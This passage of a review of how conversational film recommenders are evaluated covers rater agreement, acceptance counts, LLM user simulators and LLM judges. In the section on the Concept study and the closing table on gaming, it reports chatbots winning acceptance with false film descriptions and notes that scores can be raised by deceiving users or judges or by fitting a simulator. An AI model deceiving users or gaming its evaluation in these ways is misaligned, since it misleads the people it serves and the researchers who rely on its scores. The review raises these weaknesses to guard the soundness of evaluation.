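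Other studies report moderate agreement between raters. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), the average correlation was 0.44 across seven qualities. The three graduate students in *Where and What* reached 0.47 to 0.53 on a measure of agreement beyond chance, but they rated only 30 cases. Some qualities are easier to judge than others. The five raters in *BanglaShop-CRS* (2026), which presents shopping dialogues in Bangla, agreed strongly on fluency (0.84 out of 1) and much less on logic (0.41).

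Averages over many replies are more reliable than single ratings, but they can't show which system is better when the scores are very close. In *LumiCRS*, three systems score 3.22, 3.24 and 3.25 for informativeness. The ratings from the 58 participants had a standard deviation of about 1.4 on the same five-point scale. At that standard deviation, the average of 200 ratings has a standard error of about 0.1, so the order of these three systems could easily be due to chance.

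High-quality human ratings also cost money, and other teams can't easily repeat them. Kostric and Balog said this is why they re-tested the recommendations of seven chatbots but not their wording.

### What makes a reply meaningful to users

In *Factors Influencing the Perceived Meaningfulness of System Responses in Conversational Recommendation*, Manzoor, Cai and Jannach (2023) studied which features of a reply raise its rating. They compared KBRD with CRB-CRS, a system that finds a suitable reply in recorded conversations and adapts it. Ninety crowdworkers rated both systems' replies at nine points each, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

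The instructions were more detailed than those for the student judges. A meaningful reply had to be logical, complete and grammatical. It had to recommend a film when the user asked for one, and the film had to match the user's stated preferences. Participants could look up films they didn't know.

CRB-CRS received an average rating of 3.78 and KBRD 3.62. In a statistical model that also included participants' age, gender, education and experience, each film named in a reply was associated with a rating about 0.34 points higher, and each extra token with a rating 0.014 points lower. CRB-CRS named an average of 0.84 films per reply and KBRD 0.52. By that estimate, the extra films account for about 0.11 of the 0.16-point difference between the systems' ratings.

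The model can't show that adding a film would improve a given reply, since both systems may tend to name films when the user has just asked for one. The significance tests may also be too optimistic. Manzoor and colleagues say they adjusted for differences between participants, but their results list two groups of 801 ratings, which match the two systems rather than the participants. If the model treated ratings from the same person as independent, the tests assumed more independent evidence than there was.

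Still, the result is awkward for entity F1. These participants tended to prefer replies that named a film, whether or not the human recommender had named the same one, but pooled entity F1 is lower when a reply names a different film than when it names none.

Adding "Let me know what you think!" to every reply would lower the predicted rating by about 0.1, because longer replies carry a small penalty. The per-token version of distinct-n would also fall, so on this point it fits the ratings better than the other version.

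Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, asked what makes people satisfied with a recommender. Crowdworkers rated 600 replies and 200 whole dialogues from ReDial, so the recommender was always a person. Satisfaction with single replies had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the relevance of the recommended film. Satisfaction with whole dialogues correlated most strongly with arousing the user's interest (0.62) and completing the task (0.60). To arouse interest, the recommender had to suggest a film the user didn't know and briefly say what it was about or who was in it.

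The figure for relevance is partly due to the instructions. Siro and colleagues told workers to base their overall rating of a reply on its relevance and interestingness. They also had workers judge relevance from the user's next message, so a recommendation counted as irrelevant if the user wrote "I don't like that movie". This keeps the workers' own taste in films out of the rating, but it can't be used for a chatbot's reply in an offline test, because the next message in the recording responds to the human recommender.

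## Measures proposed in their place, and whether they follow users better

In most of the tests so far, no user reacted to the chatbot's reply. Newer measures are meant to account for users' reactions. Some count the recommendations users accept over a whole conversation, some use a program to simulate the user, and some use a language model to judge the conversation against written criteria. Researchers have compared each kind with people's opinions, though in quite different ways.

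### Counting accepted recommendations

Bernard and Balog used CRSArena-Dial, a set of 467 conversations between real users and nine chatbots. The nine chatbots use five designs, four of which each have one version for ReDial and another for OpenDialKG. The only new design is ChatCRS, which combines ChatGPT with a model that looks for films whose descriptions resemble the conversation. Each chatbot had 42 to 61 conversations, and users reported whether they felt satisfied or frustrated.

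The best of the measures they tested, "reward-per-dialogue-length", treats every turn as effort for the user:

accepted recommendations per turn = average, over all conversations, of (recommendations accepted / turns)

If one user accepts a film in a ten-turn conversation and another accepts nothing in six turns, the score is (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. Bernard and Balog also tested the success rate, the share of conversations in which the user accepts something. A third measure is the share of recommendation rounds that end in acceptance, where a round runs from a suggestion to the user's decision.

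The Kendall correlation with satisfaction was 0.78 for accepted recommendations per turn, 0.67 for the success rate, 0.32 for the share of successful rounds and 0.07 for Recall@1.

| Chatbot | Dataset | Satisfied users | Recall@1 | Accepted per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCRS | OpenDialKG | 52.3% | 31.0% | 0.037 |
| ChatCRS | ReDial | 45.3% | 3.7% | 0.025 |
| BARCOR | ReDial | 29.8% | 3.1% | 0.024 |
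| BARCOR | OpenDialKG | 14.5% | 31.2% | 0.018 |
| UniCRS | ReDial | 10.2% | 5.0% | 0.019 |
| KBRD | ReDial | 8.1% | 2.8% | 0.008 |
| CRB-CRS | ReDial | 7.9% | – | 0.023 |
| UniCRS | OpenDialKG | 4.8% | 30.8% | 0.006 |
| KBRD | OpenDialKG | 1.7% | 23.1% | 0.004 |

Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, and a correlation of 0.78 means that the measure ordered 32 of them as users did. An unrelated measure would do that well only about once in 800 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the difference between 0.78 and 0.67 is only two pairs, and parts of the satisfaction ranking are also uncertain. For instance, the ReDial version of KBRD ranks above CRB-CRS, although each satisfied only about five users.

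The correlation of 0.07 for Recall@1 is much weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only eight chatbots, because CRB-CRS had no published score, and it combines results from two datasets, ReDial and OpenDialKG. Every system scores far higher on OpenDialKG, so a joint ranking puts all four OpenDialKG versions on top whatever users thought of them. Within each dataset, the correlation is 0.33 for ReDial and 0.67 for OpenDialKG. Four chatbots per dataset are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't support the "striking disconnect" that Bernard and Balog describe. Accepted recommendations per turn still does better, because it ranks the four chatbots in each dataset exactly as users did.

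It also has an advantage over Recall@1, because the acceptances come from the same conversations that the users rated. This correlation appeared even though the acceptance labels were rough. A language model, Mistral NeMo, assigned them, and only 61 percent of its "accept" labels were right in a check against 77 hand-labelled conversations. The measure also does not capture some of what annoys people. CRB-CRS ranks fourth on it but seventh among users, some of whom said that the chatbot suggested relevant films but was slow, stubborn and prone to misunderstanding them.

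Bernard and Balog didn't correlate BLEU, distinct-n or entity F1 with satisfaction, so we can't conclude from their study that the new measure tracks satisfaction better than those three do. The correlation for distinct-n would be easy to compute, because distinct-n needs no reference replies and the 467 conversations already exist.

The main drawback is practical, because a team that has recruited real users to count the recommendations they accept could ask them whether they are satisfied. The measure saves work only if something else can replace the users.

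### A program that plays the user

Wang, Tang and colleagues built such a stand-in, called iEvaLM. They tell a language model which film the human recommended in a recording and have it play a user who wants that film. The simulated user answers questions, reacts to suggestions and stops when the chatbot recommends the film or after five rounds. In one version, the simulated user chats freely. In the other, the chatbot may only recommend something or ask about a fixed attribute such as genre, and the simulated user gives a standard answer.

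The table shows Recall@10 on ReDial in percent. For the last two columns, five people and the simulator each played the user in the same 100 cases, chatting freely.

| Chatbot | Recordings | Simulator, free chat | Simulator, attribute questions | Simulator, 100 cases | People, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 16.9 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 18 | 21 |
| BARCOR | 17.0 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 21 | 25 |
| UniCRS | 21.5 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 33 | 37 |
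| ChatGPT | 17.4 | 44.0 | 53.6 | 46 | 56 |

The 57 percent mentioned earlier for ChatGPT comes from the paper's introduction, which doesn't match the paper's results. Interaction didn't help everywhere. On OpenDialKG, attribute questions lowered UniCRS's Recall@1 from 30.8 to 18.0 percent, perhaps because it was trained only on ordinary conversation.

People and the simulator rank the four chatbots identically, and Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the simulator is a reliable alternative to human evaluators. But the people had the same instructions as the simulator, including the name of the film they were supposed to want. The test therefore shows that a language model can replace a person acting out this role, but it doesn't show whether real users behave that way. Nobody in the test reported being satisfied or frustrated.

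A simulated user that is told the target film can also give it away. If the target is *Black Panther*, a request for "a superhero film set in Wakanda" nearly names it. Hints like this would help ChatGPT more than KBRD, because ChatGPT can draw on far more information about films. Bernard and Balog object that the target might leak, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

iEvaLM's simulated users may also be too helpful. Two annotators compared their messages over several turns with those of ReDial's crowdworkers. They found the simulator's messages more useful in 40 percent of cases and the humans' in 28 percent. They even found the simulator more natural, by 35 to 17 percent. A chatbot that does well with such articulate customers might still struggle with someone who types four words and waits.

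### Giving the simulator tastes instead of a title

For their own simulators, Bernard and Balog replaced the target film with the goal of finding any film that fits a description, such as a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman, and learning details about it, such as the plot and the director. One simulator prompts a language model to decide at each turn whether to continue and then write the next message. The other follows an agenda, a list of planned steps that it updates by rules, and uses a language model only to understand and produce text. They ran 200 conversations for each pair of simulator and chatbot, except one pair that crashed.

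They then ranked the chatbots by accepted recommendations per turn and compared that ranking with real users' satisfaction. The Kendall correlation was 0.37 for the language model and 0.14 for the agenda. With nine systems, a measure unrelated to satisfaction would reach 0.37 about one time in ten.

The scores were no closer to those from real users. The language model's scores were off by 0.015 on average, nearly as much as the average real-user score of 0.018. The agenda-based simulator's scores were off by 0.107. It gave its highest score by far, 0.298, to the OpenDialKG version of KBRD, which had satisfied about one of 59 real users.

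Bernard and Balog suggest that the language model is already good enough to compare versions of the same chatbot, and report that it ordered those pairs correctly except for UniCRS. But in their published scores, BARCOR's two versions are also in the wrong order, so the model got two of the four pairs right, which is no better than chance. The differences in both failed pairs are tiny, though.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Concept*, also hide the target. Their simulated users want a film that combines certain genres, and pretend to know nothing about films except what the chatbot tells them. Each user has one of twelve moods, such as curiosity or boredom, and belongs to one of four age groups. GPT-3.5 played these users in 6,720 conversations with four chatbots.

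On ReDial, the simulated users accepted a recommendation from ChatCRS in 71 percent of conversations, and from each of the other three systems in less than 2 percent. Much of this success came from false descriptions, which the simulated users believed. On OpenDialKG, 75 percent of the films they accepted from ChatCRS didn't match their preferences. Two human checkers found that the simulated users accepted a film whose description clearly didn't suit them only 7 percent of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the mismatches.

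A chatbot can raise its score on any measure that counts acceptances by claiming that every film is exactly what the user asked for, because the user can't find out otherwise until watching it. Acceptance also depends on the moods assigned to the simulated users. On ReDial, ChatCRS persuaded all the users in the "anticipation" group but only 13 percent of the bored ones, so a team could change the average substantially by choosing a different mix of moods.

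Work from 2026 treats the realism of simulators as an open problem. *Towards Fast Domain Adaptation and Fine-Grained User Simulation* (2026) criticises existing simulators for relying on fixed prompts that don't transfer to new products, and for failing to reproduce people's language styles and changing preferences. The paper presents a rival simulator, so its criticism may not be impartial, but *SR-Agent* (2026) cites an evaluation in which simulators still deviated systematically from human behaviour. *SimInter* (2026) bases its simulated users on interview-style profiles, and *ConvApparel* (2026) offers a dataset and a framework for checking simulators.

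### LLM judges with written criteria

An LLM judge can grade any conversation, whether the user was real or simulated. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models*, propose a judge called CoRE that scores twelve qualities from 0 to 4:

| Group | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Actions in the dialogue | Coherence, recovery from mistakes, taking the initiative |
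| Language | Grammar, naturalness, appropriateness |
| Recommended items | Fit with the user's interests, novelty, diversity |
| Content of replies | Relevance to the recommended items, explanations, factual accuracy |

The judge has separate instructions for each quality. For coherence, it starts at 4 and takes off a point for each reply that doesn't fit what the user wanted. Four copies of GPT-4o-mini then read the scores, playing an ordinary user, a film expert, a linguist and a specialist in interface design. They debate for up to four rounds how likely they would be to use the system, on a scale from 0 to 100, and CoRE averages their final answers.

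For comparison, people rated 80 conversations between an iEvaLM-style simulator and four chatbots. The table shows Spearman correlations with their overall ratings.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CoRE, after the debate | 0.70 |
| Average of the twelve scores, Llama-3-70B | 0.68 |
| Average of the twelve scores, GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 |
| Average of the twelve scores, Ministral-8B | 0.56 |
| Persuasiveness, as scored in iEvaLM | 0.28 |
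| Recall@1 | 0.14 |
| Recall@10 | 0.08 |

This correlation is far higher than Recall@k's, and higher than nearly all the reply-level correlations for BLEU in other studies. The debate hardly seems worth the extra effort, because with 80 conversations the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.56 to 0.80, which easily includes the plain average from Llama-3-70B. Chen, Dai and colleagues left out BLEU because the recordings contain no reference replies for these new conversations.

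The models' agreement with human raters varied a lot between qualities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o-mini reached about 0.7 for naturalness and for taking the initiative. No model exceeded 0.34 for diversity of the recommended films. The models also distinguished poorly between the qualities. Llama-3-8B ranked the four chatbots in nearly the same order on all twelve, which the human raters did not.

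GPT-4o-mini played the user, powered ChatCRS and acted as one of the judges, so it could have favoured its own style. That can't explain the whole result, because Llama-3-70B agreed with people just as well. CoRE ranks ChatCRS first overall, followed by BARCOR, UniCRS and KBRD. This ranking has some independent support, because real users' satisfaction in CRSArena-Dial followed the same order on both datasets. By contrast, iEvaLM puts UniCRS above BARCOR.

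Concept uses GPT-3.5 as a judge for some of its six criteria and simple counts for others:

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Quality | Suitable recommendations in few turns |
| Reliability | The same recommendation when the user rephrases a message |
| Cooperation | Clear, honest, relevant replies of sensible length |
| Social awareness | Empathy and rapport |
| Identity | Persuading without misleading |
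| Coordination | Serving different kinds of user equally well |

In the reliability test, ChatCRS recommended entirely different films in 48 percent of cases when the user's message changed in wording but not in meaning. None of the older measures would detect this inconsistency.

Huang and colleagues had two people give overall ratings to 120 conversations, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the judge's. All 120 conversations involved ChatCRS, so the result shows that the judge has some ability to tell good conversations from bad ones but doesn't test whether it ranks chatbots correctly. *Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports strong agreement between an error-marking judge and the majority of human annotators, but its 50 ReDial dialogues also came from a single chatbot.

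### How steady the human ratings are

All these correlations are useful only if the human ratings are a good standard. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller and colleagues had 124 crowdworkers read 200 ReDial dialogues and rate 18 qualities from 1 to 5, imagining they were the person looking for a film. After the researchers removed careless workers, each dialogue had about five ratings. The table shows how reliable the average of those ratings is.

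| Quality | Reliability of about five ratings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, satisfaction | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.67 |
| Understanding of the user | 0.65 |
| Novelty | 0.59 |
| Explanations | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.41 |

These figures are corrected for some raters being stricter than others. Without that correction, reliability was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. The raters broadly agreed on which dialogues were better, but not on whether a given dialogue deserved a 3 or a 4. The usual formula for combining ratings implies that satisfaction would need nine or ten raters per dialogue to reach a reliability of 0.8, and humanness about thirty.

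The raters also had trouble separating the qualities. Thirteen of the 18 qualities fell into three tight groups, which suggests that people formed a general impression and rated most qualities to match it. LLM judges that blur the qualities together may be similar to people in this respect, at least on these dialogues.

Single ratings have low reliability, 0.30 for satisfaction, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. The limit is roughly the square root of the reliability, or 0.55 here. CoRE scored 0.70, above this limit, even though its raters had eight conversations each, which works out at one rating per conversation. This is probably because their task was easier. All of Müller's dialogues were between two people, while CoRE's included some of the weakest chatbots in the field alongside ChatCRS, which was built on GPT-4o-mini. A judge could get a high correlation there mainly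 by recognising ChatCRS. It might do much worse at comparing two good systems, which is the comparison most researchers now want to make.

Müller and colleagues recommend treating an LLM judge as a single rater whose scores need to be checked and combined with those of other raters. Running the same model five times doesn't really do this, because all five runs share the same biases. Their study is also limited because outside raters can agree perfectly about a conversation and still be wrong about how the user felt. Of the studies here, only CRSArena-Dial includes reports from the users themselves.

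### Cost, repeatability and gaming

| Measure | What a team needs | Same score if rerun | An easy way to raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference replies | Yes, with the same settings | Imitate crowdworkers' phrasing |
| Distinct-n | Only the chatbot's replies | Yes, with the same settings | Add film titles or odd wording |
| Entity F1 | Reference replies and a program that finds names | Yes, with the same program and database | Repeat names from the conversation |
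| Accepted recommendations | Live users | No | Describe films falsely |
| User simulator | A language model and a chatbot that runs live | Only with the same model and prompts | Train on what the simulator accepts |
| LLM judge | A language model and written criteria | Only with the same model and prompts | Sound sure about films the judge doesn't know |

The older measures take seconds on an ordinary computer. Chen, Dai and colleagues generated 18,112 conversations, and scoring each on twelve qualities takes about 217,000 requests to a judge model before any debate begins. That is affordable with a small model, but impractical to repeat after every change to a chatbot. Human ratings can be affordable too. Müller and colleagues paid £3.75 per batch of ten dialogues, or about £465 in all. Testing with live users takes more effort, because every chatbot has to run reliably enough to talk to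 them, and Bernard and Balog describe how hard it was to get published systems working.

Repeatability is a bigger problem for judges and simulators. Huang and colleagues fixed the model's random settings so that others could reproduce their results, but this helps only as long as the company keeps offering the model. OpenAI has already withdrawn text-davinci-003, which simulated the users in iEvaLM. Downloadable models, such as Mistral NeMo, avoid the risk of withdrawal. But switching models can change the results. Two sizes of Qwen-3 ranked CoRE's four chatbots in nearly opposite orders for novelty.

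Much stronger models have appeared since these studies. They may well be better judges, but they won't necessarily be better at imitating typical users, who are often brief and undecided.

Teams can game every measure in the table, but they can game the newer ones more thoroughly. *SimRec* (2026) trains recommenders on simulated interactions, and cites several other recent systems that do something similar. This is a sensible way to get training data, but if a team then tests the chatbot on the same simulator, a high score may only mean that the chatbot has learned patterns specific to that simulator. Testing with a different simulator, built on a different model, would be a minimum precaution.

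These weaknesses justify keeping the older measures beside the new ones. Like human raters, a judge that reads one conversation at a time misses stock sentences repeated across conversations, which distinct-n would catch. A confident false description may impress a judge and persuade a simulated user, but it raises entity F1 only if it names the right entities. BLEU remains a quick check for broken output, and it will still give the same replies the same score in ten years. If a judge's score rises sharply while the other scores collapse, researchers should read the replies before publishing.

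As with BLEU, it also helps to publish the scored text, in this case with the judge's exact model version and instructions, so that others can check the result when the original model is no longer available.
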